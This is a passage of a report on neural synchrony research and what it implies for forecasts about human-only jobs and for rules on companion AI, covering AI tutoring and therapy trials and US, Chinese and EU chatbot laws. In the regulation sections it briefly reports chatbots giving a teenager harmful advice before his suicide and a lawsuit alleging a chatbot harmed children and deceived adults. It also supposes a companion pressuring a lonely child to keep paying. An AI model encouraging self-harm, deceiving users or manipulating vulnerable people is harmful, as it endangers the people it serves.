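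$$\hat{y}_A(t)=\sum_{k} w_{A,k}\,x_k(t), \qquad c=\operatorname{corr}\big(\hat{y}_A(t),\,y_B(t)\big)$$

$x_k(t)$ are the numbers that represent the words at time $t$, and $w_{A,k}$ are the weights learned from the speaker. $\hat{y}_A(t)$ is the activity they predict, $y_B(t)$ is the listener's recorded activity, and $c$ is the coupling between the predicted and recorded activity. Unlike an ordinary synchrony score, which shows only that two signals match, this one shows that they match because of something in the words. The researchers included the speech's acoustic features, phonemes and word rate in the same model so that their effects would not be mistaken for effects of meaning.

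Within one person, about 80% of the model's success came from weights that worked for both speaking and listening. Between partners, coupling appeared mainly on the right side of the brain, around the temporo-parietal junction, and in the precuneus, near the midline at the back. People who never talked to each other also had similar weights in many language areas, though real partners' weights were more alike. Much of what lets a listener follow a speaker therefore seems to be common to people who speak the same language, and conversation partners seem to share something more.

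The calculation needs a transcript and a listener, and uses the speaker's brain activity only to set the weights. A synthetic voice that spoke the same words would have the same embeddings, so the model would predict the same response in the listener. The prediction could still fail, because the areas where partners coupled most are also associated with thinking about other people's minds, and those areas may respond differently when a listener knows the voice is synthetic.

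Playing people a recording of an AI would not be enough either, because they have to be able to answer back. Zada and colleagues' model predicted brain activity in conversation better when it was trained on conversation than when it was trained on people listening to a story. The improvement was 41% for listening and 49% for speaking.

### Synchrony between machines

Two machines can show something like synchrony with each other. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, first recorded individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice interacting freely. They looked for patterns of activity across many neurons that rose and fell together in both animals. These shared patterns accounted for about 30% of the variation in activity in neurons that inhibit others, compared with about 5% in neurons that excite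 others. The shared patterns disappeared when a divider separated the mice, and activity in mice from different pairs was no more correlated than expected by chance.

Shared movement explained only part of the mice's shared neural patterns. Most of their behaviour was uncoordinated, and the patterns also reflected what the partner alone was doing. This roughly fits the mutual prediction hypothesis. The shared patterns were largest in pairs that fought a lot.

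The researchers then trained two small AI programs in a simple simulated arena. The explorer earned rewards for visiting new tiles and the chaser for running into the explorer. Each had its own artificial neural network of 256 units and could see only part of the arena. As they learned to chase and avoid each other, the two networks developed shared patterns too. Programs that earned nothing for collisions developed almost none, even when the researchers gave them the same view of the arena, which is a stricter control for a shared stimulus than most human studies use.

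In a last test, the researchers deleted the chaser's ten strongest shared patterns while it was playing. It caught the explorer less often and lost sight of it more often. Deleting a similar amount of other activity made no significant difference. Zhang, Phi and colleagues conclude that the shared patterns drive social interaction. The experiment does show that the chaser needed the information in those patterns, but not that the match between the two networks helped it chase. The patterns contain information about where the explorer is and what it is doing, which the chaser would also need to catch a replay of the explorer's moves, with no second network present.

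UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* quotes Weizhe Hong, who led the research, as saying that the discovery "fundamentally changes how we think about social behavior across all intelligent systems". The research paper is more careful and acknowledges that the programs lack much of what happens between real animals. Its result is still a problem for the irreplaceability argument, because nobody thinks the chaser and the explorer comfort each other or form an attachment. Shared activity can therefore arise without the benefits therapists have in mind.

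Language models raise the same difficulty. In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired six small, older models in role-played conversations of up to eight turns. At each turn they recorded a model's internal activity just before it replied, and tested how well a simple formula could predict one model's activity from its partner's. Prediction was worse when one model only read the conversation, and collapsed when they matched a model's activity to its partner's in later turns.

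Some of this predictability is unsurprising, because a model that is about to reply already holds information about its reply, which its partner reads next. Pairs with higher scores also did better in the role-play, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 within each group of models. But two of the three groups had only six pairs. In one of them, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.27 after the researchers controlled for how well the models follow instructions, below the roughly 0.88 needed for significance with six pairs. The link may therefore come from better models doing better at everything. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say they use "neural synchrony" as a metaphor and warn readers not to take it as evidence of consciousness.

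### People working with current AI systems

Researchers could run the same calculation on a person and a machine by recording someone's brain during a live conversation with an AI, saving the model's internal activity, and testing whether each predicted the other. Different teams already have the parts needed for this experiment.

*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) recorded EEG while people talked with an AI in real time. They took a ten-round spelling test with an OpenAI voice agent and responded to 60 sentences from an agent that ran on Google's Gemini. The aim was to detect mental effort and agreement from the recordings, and the study did not look for coupling between the participants' brains and the model. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) compared language models with the brain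 activity of seven Japanese speakers, second by second, as they talked with other people from inside an fMRI scanner.

An AI can also affect synchrony between two people. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) measured EEG synchrony between two people who shared control of a task with a third teammate, which was an AI in 12 teams and a person in 10. Synchrony did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team in the first session. By the second, all-human teams had more synchrony in the alpha and beta rhythms, and teams with an AI had more in the slower delta and theta rhythms.

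The researchers interpreted the higher delta and theta scores in AI teams as stronger coupling between the two people. By the same standard, the alpha and beta scores indicate stronger coupling in the all-human teams. Some of these differences probably arose by chance, because the study compared 22 teams across four rhythms, several sessions and several levels of difficulty. The experiment gives no clear reason to think that an AI teammate weakens or strengthens synchrony between its human teammates.

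## What do the findings imply for forecasts about human-only roles?

Forecasts about AI and work often predict that people will keep doing teaching, therapy and care work. Findings on neural synchrony add little to these forecasts. Synchrony could help explain why a human gets better results than a machine, but researchers can now test whether humans do, by giving some people a human tutor or therapist and others an AI. In the largest tutoring trial so far, the AI tutors did about as well as the humans. There is less evidence on therapy. The best-supported reason to expect people to keep some of these jobs is that many people want a human even when the machine is as good.

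### Four meanings of "human-only"

Someone who calls a job human-only could mean any of these:

1. Machines cannot do it, however much they improve.
2. Machines can do it, but humans get better results.
3. People prefer a human, even if the results are no better.
4. Law or custom reserves it for a human, as most countries do with judges.

The economist Daniel Susskind notes in *What will remain for people to do* that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet the game was more popular in 2022 than it had been for decades, because people like to watch humans play. Someone in 1997 could therefore have correctly predicted that computers would become unbeatable and still have been wrong to conclude that professional chess would die out.

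Evidence on synchrony would show that machines cannot do a job only if all five premises of the irreplaceability argument held in their strictest form, with the benefit coming only through synchrony with a human. The weaker claim that humans get better results requires only that synchrony produce some of the benefit and that the machine be unable to make up for it by other means. Suppose a human tutor raises a pupil's score by 7 points, 3 of them through synchrony. A program that raises it by 8 points is the better tutor, and one that raises it by 5 is worse. A forecaster who knows about the 3 points still can't tell which program a company will build.

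People can prefer humans in a role even if the premises of the synchrony argument are false. Synchrony may be part of why people enjoy each other's company, but forecasters can observe people's choices directly. A legislature can also reserve a job for humans on any grounds, such as accountability, regardless of what happens in people's brains.

### What forecasters base their predictions on

MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* describes how the school's Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon tried to measure which work depends on human abilities. Their measure, EPOCH, covers empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. They sorted about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations into 750 clusters and scored each cluster for its risk of automation, its potential for AI assistance and its reliance on the five abilities. Then they compared the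 scores with changes in US employment from 2016 to 2024. All five abilities were associated with job growth. Hope, which includes leadership, had the strongest association, followed by opinion.

Empathy and presence are the closest of the five to synchrony, and neither led the list. Loaiza and Rigobon describe their regressions as non-causal in *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). The dates are a bigger problem for using the result as a forecast, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and for most of the period nurses and counsellors faced no competition from a machine that could hold a conversation.

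Rigobon (2026) comes closest to citing brain research. In the slides, titled *The EPOCH of AI*, a column headed "Neuroscience" pairs each weakness of AI with a human capacity. The entry for relationships is "enactive social cognition", the idea that people come to understand each other by interacting and not just by working out each other's thoughts. The slides don't mention synchrony research, though it would fit that idea.

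*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026) compared an index of AI exposure with what workers find meaningful in their tasks. Tasks that rely on empathy, relationships or being there in person were less exposed, which is consistent with EPOCH. The most exposed tasks involved creativity, which is a human strength in EPOCH. *Feeling Economics*, a review of 58 sources, also predicts that AI will take over cognitive tasks and raise the value of emotional skill.

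The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, start from the opposite end. They suppose that machines can do everything and ask what would be left. Their answer includes "nostalgic jobs", in which people hire a human because they want a human, and they suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. For such jobs to survive, three things have to hold:

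- People can tell the human from the machine. A robot priest with a deep understanding of the human mind might pass for a person.
- They still want the human when the machine does as well or better. An artificial judge might give fairer and more humane judgments.
- They have enough income to pay for human services.

Even then, if too few nostalgic jobs survive, wages could fall below what people need to live on. Korinek and Juelfs do discuss the brain, but as a benchmark for machines. They cite an estimate that about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would replicate the brain's computing power, and point out that the leading supercomputer of the time could already do a thousand times as many.

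Susskind gives three reasons why people might keep some work. It can be efficient to leave humans the tasks where machines outperform them least, people may prefer a human, and they may think it morally necessary to have one. He separates understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them, and believes AI has made no progress on the second. A dying person may want somebody to share their suffering, not only to manage it well. That argument depends on whether a machine can be conscious, not on synchrony. Susskind also warns that tastes change, and that people may stop insisting on a human once machines do a job much better.

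Another forecast has even less to do with relationships. Fortune reported in April 2026 that a Yale researcher expects many jobs to stay human because computing power will go to more valuable uses. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* considers the prediction that human connections will give people structure and meaning once work no longer does. Its author is "afraid" that the prediction is right.

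The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, expects it by 2047.

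By that definition, an AI has to beat a very good online tutor or therapist. The milestone leaves out the physical part of jobs such as nursing or childcare. It is also a forecast about results, so it could come true even if most clients still chose human therapists. Among the experts, 68.4% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, as did 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters. The institute's summary gives no neural evidence for either forecast.

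The language of synchrony has reached education policy. In the National Education Policy Center's *Learning Brains*, Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at Edinburgh, describes how hyperscanning of teachers and pupils has led to proposals for lessons that strengthen the link between their brains. He also quotes a passage, attributed to the OECD, which predicts that future jobs will demand "the networking of individual brains". The passage explains this as social intelligence and interpersonal skill, which employers can assess without measuring brain activity.

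### Trials of AI tutors

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study, in the summer of 2026. It analysed data from 2,383 students, mostly aged 18 to 23. Each student took a practice test before an hour-long session and another test after it. In the session, the student worked with a human tutor on a live video call, worked with an AI tutor in a text chat, or watched unrelated videos. The 13 AI tutors were built on models that included GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, a small model whose weights anyone can download.

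Students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos. Students with a human tutor gained 0.58 points more than those with an AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points in favour of humans to 1.03 in favour of AI. Students could see and hear the human tutors over live video, which allows people to synchronise, while the AI tutors used only text. Even at the end of the interval most favourable to humans, the AI tutors produced about three-quarters of the human tutors' gain over the videos. If synchrony contributed much to the human tutors' success, the AI tutors produced most of the same benefit without it.

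Northcutt and colleagues describe AI and human tutoring as equivalent, but their standard was generous. They accepted any difference smaller than 4.09 points, about 60% of the human tutors' advantage over no tutoring. The AI tutors met that standard for mathematics but not for verbal reasoning, where human tutors had the higher average. The combined test also had fewer than two degrees of freedom, which means it had very little independent information. A small number of human tutors probably taught many of the sessions, so the result may depend on how good those few people were.

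The trial measured only what students could do immediately afterwards. It also had no group who practised questions alone, so some of the gain, including the gain with human tutors, may have come from the practice and not from the tutor.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools, run in May and June 2025. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a maths question wrong, the platform connected them by text chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. A human checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

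Pupils who had worked with LearnLM solved 66.2% of the first questions on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for human tutors and 56.2% for pupils who had only written hints. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over the human tutors had a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so LearnLM probably did at least as well. But human supervisors rewrote or edited about a quarter of its messages, so the result reflects a human and a machine working together. Most often they changed the pace, because pupils got fed up with being questioned after they had found the answer. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet a returning pupil by name, which LearnLM couldn't do because nobody had given it a record of past sessions.

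With younger children, the human's main contribution may be getting them to use the software. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials in which primary-school pupils were given an AI reading platform to use either alone or with an adult in the room to keep them engaged. Nearly half of the pupils left to themselves never used it. Having an adult there raised use by one to four minutes a week, though use remained low. Keeping a child at the screen is a human job, but synchrony is not needed to explain why it works.

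### Trials of therapy chatbots

*The Digital Mirror* describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, in 210 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half used the chatbot and the rest were on a waiting list. Users' symptoms improved significantly, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that they trusted the chatbot about as much as a professional. The trial shows that the chatbot worked better than no treatment, but it did not compare the chatbot with a therapist.

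In 2025, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy with human therapists, or a waiting list. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports that the AI group improved on a 21-point anxiety scale by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 more than the waiting list.

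Those two figures are almost the same, so group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting, and the AI beat a treatment that wasn't working, at least for that symptom. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the groups. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be a second report on the same trial, reports that group therapy did reduce depression. A one-to-one therapist might also have done more than a group.

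Students who felt a stronger therapeutic alliance with the AI improved more. Researchers have often used the same link between alliance and recovery to argue indirectly that synchrony helps clients, but here it appeared with a partner that has no brain. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, also reports that users form an alliance with chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa. They rated the alliance at 3.36 out of 5 and the emotional bond at 3.80, close to the scores that clients give human therapists for cognitive behavioural therapy.

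Other results are less favorable to chatbots. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment in 185 adults. They found no significant differences between the groups for depression or anxiety, though the trial was a small pilot. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy* also points out that most chatbot studies cover mild to moderate problems and often exclude people at high risk. Human therapists have to treat high-risk patients too, including people who are suicidal.

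Many therapists believe they synchronise with a patient's face and tone of voice, so text therapy with a human therapist offers a clue about how much these matter. A trial compared it with video sessions, and Mark Olfson, a Columbia psychiatrist who didn't take part, told The Star's *Study finds evidence that text-based therapy eases depression* (2025) that patients with milder depression "might reasonably be offered a choice" between the two. But mothers and children also synchronised by text, so we can't tell from the trial whether synchrony was absent or unimportant.

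### The same reply with a different label

Some experiments vary only who people believe wrote to them. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, people rated replies to medical questions on an online forum. Either ChatGPT or a doctor had written each reply, and the researchers varied which author they named. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the doctors' 2.60. Readers also rated replies higher when they thought a doctor had written them, whoever the actual author was. The two effects added together, so the highest ratings went to ChatGPT replies that the researchers had attributed to a doctor.

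Disclosing that an AI wrote a reply can cancel out its advantage over a human reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but when the replies were accurately labeled, people felt equally heard by both.

Yet *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people don't always choose the source they rate higher. This may be the most useful result for forecasters, because customers choose services rather than rate them blind. Synchrony can't explain why a doctor's name raised the ratings in the forum experiment, because the readers had no live exchange with anyone.

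A rating of a single message doesn't show whether a patient will recover. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) applied the same design to treatment. The trial gave 263 adults feedback either from a human or from an AI whose feedback a psychologist checked, and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. A trial like this can separate the feedback's effect on patients' symptoms from the label's effect.

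### Forecasting one tutor's job

This section describes what a forecaster would need to know to predict whether GRE tutors will still have work in a few years, and how much of that *StudentBench* provides.

| Quantity | What the trial supplies |
|---|---|
| Gain from a human tutor | About 6.7 points more than no tutoring, after one hour |
| Gain from an AI tutor | 6.15 points more than no tutoring, averaged over the AI tutors |
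| Share of the human gain due to synchrony | Nothing, since nobody recorded any brains |
| Cost of a session | $75 for a human, $0.07 to $21.24 for an AI |
| What students would pay extra for a human | Nothing, since the researchers chose the tutors |
| Whether the gain lasts | Nothing |

A student who cares about the score, the price and the company will hire the human if

$$v\,g + p > c$$

where $g$ is the number of extra points the human gives, $v$ is what one point is worth to the student, $p$ is what the student would pay just to have a human, and $c$ is the difference in price. Take an AI tutor that performs at the average and costs $5, so that $c$ is $70, and a student who values a point at $20. With a gap of 0.58 points, the better result is worth about $12, and the student will hire the human only if human company is worth more than $58. With a gap of 2.18 points, the figure drops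 to about $26.

Most of the forecast therefore depends on $p$, which nobody has measured for this job. The forecast has no separate term for synchrony. If half of a human tutor's effect turned out to come through synchrony, $g$ would not change, because the trial measured the human tutors with whatever synchrony they had. The finding could matter for a later forecast if it gave a reason to think AI tutors would never improve beyond a certain point, but these AI tutors had already come close to the humans using only text.

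The table would have more gaps for a therapist. None of the trials above compared a chatbot with an individual therapist, and cost is harder to estimate when the alternative for many people is no therapy. A forecaster would also need separate figures for people in crisis and people who want a few techniques for managing worry.

### Where synchrony still deserves some weight

Trials that replace people with machines leave some questions open because they last for an hour or a few weeks and recruit students and people with milder problems. No one is going to randomly assign babies to be raised by machines, so forecasts about infant care have to rely partly on evidence about how care works. Synchrony research is most useful there. The study that followed mothers and their babies into adulthood and the experiment with synchronised mice make it more plausible that something in close contact matters,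 though neither shows that the partner has to be human. An adult may respond warmly to a message because a doctor's name is on it, but a label can't explain why a baby settles in its mother's arms.

Synchrony might also affect how long a preference for humans lasts. Susskind expects tastes to shift as machines improve. If the wish for human company comes from how brains develop during early contact with other people, it may shift more slowly than a taste for handmade furniture. Nobody has tested this, but a forecaster could follow the same people for several years to see whether heavy users of good chatbots stop choosing humans.

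Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that human care gives infants a lasting benefit that no machine could match. We would expect to find synchrony between infants and carers if that were true, but also if it were false, because shared surroundings produce synchrony too. If the existing findings are 1.2 times as likely in the first case as in the second, the forecast rises from 30% to about 34%.

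The synchrony findings change forecasts about infant care only slightly, and those forecasts have firmer support elsewhere. Babies need someone to lift, feed and wash them, and parents decide who does it. Synchrony would start to matter to the forecasts once a robot could do all of that safely and some parents were willing to let it.

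## What do the findings imply for rules on companion AI?

Lawmakers have regulated companion AI without using research on neural synchrony. Their rules respond mainly to suicides, sexual content, deception and emotional dependence, and the evidence on those comes from chat records and studies of users. Synchrony findings would add little because the experiments compare people who meet in person with people who talk remotely, while rules on chatbots depend on how chatbots affect their users and what those users would otherwise be doing.

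### The rules in late 2026

California and New York have each passed two laws on companion AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law for under-18s in September 2026, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). New York's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), protects users of all ages, and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) adds limits for under-18s.

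Illinois restricts AI therapy through its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article.

| Rule | Starts | Main requirements | Main harms it targets |
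|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | A notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a person; a suicide protocol; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break | Suicide, deception, sexual content |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Age checks; default limits for minors of one hour a session and two hours a day; no simulated romance or claims of feelings; risk assessments | Self-harm, dependence, sexual content |
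| New York, 2025 law | November 2025 | A suicide protocol; a notice at the start and every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | Suicide, deception |
| New York, 2026 law | January 2027 | Age checks; 12 "unsafe" features barred for minors | Simulated relationships, self-harm, sexual content |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No AI therapy; no AI conversations with a therapist's clients | Treatment by unqualified providers |
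| China | July 2026 | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; a reminder every two hours; contact with a guardian or emergency contact when a life is at risk | Dependence, damage to real relationships |

Under California's new law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis helpline. It must tell a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. News coverage has simplified these rules. For example, Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

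The new law also deletes the older law's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but most of the replacements don't start until July 2027. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, so minors may go without the reminder for six months unless another law covers the interval.

California's daily limit applies to each company separately. A 14-year-old who uses chatbots from three companies could talk to them for six hours a day without a parent changing any settings. Companies must have their first independent audit by 2029, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers many specialist companion apps.

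New York's 2026 law covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for tools such as customer-service bots that can't discuss anything else. Companies may offer the 12 features only to users they have verified are adults. With everyone else, a chatbot may not claim human emotions, flatter the user, give personal opinions, or imply a personal or professional relationship with them. It also may not use personal matters the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier.

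These limits could restrict useful tutoring as well as companionship. If a program remembered that a 15-year-old had been nervous about an exam last week and called itself her tutor, it might break the law in two ways. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, points out that several categories are vague or undefined, so companies can't easily tell when an ordinary responsive conversation becomes illegal.

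Twelve states had some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have joined Illinois and Nevada in restricting AI therapy, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Tennessee only stops companies from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional, while Maine bars AI from providing therapy.

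Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, finds odd gaps in these therapy laws. Illinois's law doesn't cover physicians, so a psychologist can face a penalty for using an AI tool that a psychiatrist may use with the same patient. Patients can also talk to an unregulated chatbot at home. Utah instead lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the chatbot is AI and don't sell identifiable health data.

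Congress has proposed many rules for AI companions but enacted few. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Civil liberties groups call its language too broad (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). A separate bill addresses children's emotional dependence without a ban (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

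The House passed its own child-safety package in June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that its future was unclear because the Senate's versions differ. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

The EU has no law specifically on companion AI. Its AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that manipulates people, or exploits a vulnerability such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pressed a lonely 12-year-old to keep paying for its friendship might fall under that ban, but a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely.

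Regulators can also act under European data-protection law. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion app, €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, but its resolution has no legal force.

### Do lawmakers mention synchrony?

The California, New York and Illinois statutes above do not mention neural synchrony, co-regulation or brain activity, nor does Latham & Watkins' summary of China's rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee attributes SB 243 to concerns about mental health and real-world relationships. In the Senate, Prinstein's testimony for the American Psychological Association came closest to these subjects, because he linked early brain growth to subtle responses from caregivers. Among the advisories, Fairplay appeals to attunement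 in its warning about AI toys. Both arguments are about how adults respond to children, which researchers can observe without recording anyone's brain.

Illinois allows only humans to be therapists, but this doesn't show that it accepted the irreplaceability argument. The law also bars unlicensed humans from offering therapy, however well they might synchronise with clients, and its stated purpose is to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. It exempts clergy, peer support and self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy, so the legislature did not treat licensed human contact as the only acceptable source of help.

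### What studies of users show

Chat records are the strongest evidence for crisis rules. Lecher reports that Adam Raine, the Californian teenager SB 1119 is named after, died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him harmful advice. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot harmed children and deceived adults.

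We can't determine from individual deaths whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. If 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, about 100 of a chatbot's million teenage users would do so even if the chatbot had no effect. But a single transcript in which a chatbot encourages self-harm is enough to show that the company needs a safeguard such as a crisis protocol, whether or not chatbots raise the overall rate.

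The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos did. Daily use over a week also reduced loneliness, but a week is too short to show whether people come to rely on a companion or see less of their friends.

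Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran a longer experiment in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. Voice seemed to help at first, but its advantage faded among heavy users.

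The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to chatbots more. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have felt without one.

The four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults, in which chatbot conversations left people lonelier, is better evidence that chatbots can cause harm. The effect could still be tiny, because an experiment with two groups of 6,000 would reliably detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, which few people would notice in their own lives. But a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few users, who are the people that rules on dependence are mostly meant to protect.

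Aldhalimi cites a US survey of 1,058 adolescents and young adults in which 13% had used generative AI for mental health advice. Of those users, 93% (about 128 people) found it helpful, though some who found it useless may have stopped early or forgotten trying it. Aldhalimi also reports that about 40% of adolescents who need mental health care get none. For those adolescents, the trials in which therapy chatbots did better than a waiting list matter more than any comparison with a therapist.

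An analysis of *SB 1119* (2026) prepared for the California Assembly Judiciary Committee acknowledges that companion chatbots can offer support and comfort as well as cause harm. Opponents of bans put more weight on the benefits. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, argues that companions can act as therapists, tutors or coaches for minors, and that the GUARD Act leaves parents no say.

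### What does time with a companion replace?

Mothers and adolescents show modestly more synchrony in person than by text or video. This doesn't show that a teenager loses something by talking to a chatbot, because both partners in those studies were human and the studies didn't measure what chatbot users would otherwise have done with their time. An hour with a chatbot could replace an hour of time with friends, television or sleep.

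The net effect of using a companion is

$$\Delta = h\,b_c - \sum_j d_j\,b_j$$

where $h$ is the time spent with the companion and $b_c$ is the benefit of each hour, which is negative if the chatbot does harm. $d_j$ is the time taken from activity $j$, such as seeing friends, and $b_j$ is the benefit of an hour of that activity. The times taken from all the activities add up to $h$.

Suppose an hour with friends is worth 10 points to a teenager, an hour of television 2, and an hour with a chatbot 4. The teenager gains 2 points for each hour of television the chatbot replaces and loses 6 for each hour with friends. If the chatbot replaces some of both, the teenager breaks even when a quarter of the chatbot time would otherwise have been spent with friends.

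Synchrony research informs only a small part of this calculation. It might help explain why an hour with friends is worth 10 points in person and 8 on a video call. It doesn't measure what an hour with the chatbot is worth or how much of that hour replaces time with friends. A shy teenager might also practise a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then see friends more often, which would make $d$ negative for that activity.

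Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion. Among the users, 80% spent more time with friends than with the companion, and 6% spent less. Most users haven't replaced their friends with AI, but they may still see friends less than they otherwise would. To measure that, researchers would need to know how the same teenagers spent their time before they started using companions, or compare them with similar teenagers who had no access.

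China's rules address displacement most directly, by barring companies from designing a service to replace real social interaction or damage users' real relationships. This is hard to enforce, because a company can record how long someone uses an app but not whom they would otherwise have seen. California's time limits are cruder but easier to check, and they limit how much time a companion can take from teenagers' friends or sleep. They also restrict teenagers who would otherwise only have watched television.

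### Could a rule use synchrony?

A ban on AI companions for minors needs evidence that they harm children or displace something better. A child's inability to synchronise with a chatbot isn't such evidence, since a child can't synchronise with a diary either, and nobody proposes banning diaries. A legislature that had evidence of harm or displacement wouldn't need to cite synchrony.

Opponents of the ban can't rely on synchrony either. Even if a child's brain followed a chatbot's voice as closely as a parent's, the chatbot could still encourage the child to self-harm or keep secrets. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), another ITIF report, makes a stronger case against blanket bans by recommending parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

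There is a stronger case for using synchrony research in policy on babies. A government that wants to protect infants' time with their carers can cite the benefits of early contact, including the study that followed premature babies into adulthood. But that study measured how mothers and children behaved, and the most direct policies, such as parental leave and enough staff in nurseries, are not about AI. Synchrony scores also can't show how many weeks of leave to fund or how many babies one nursery worker can look after.

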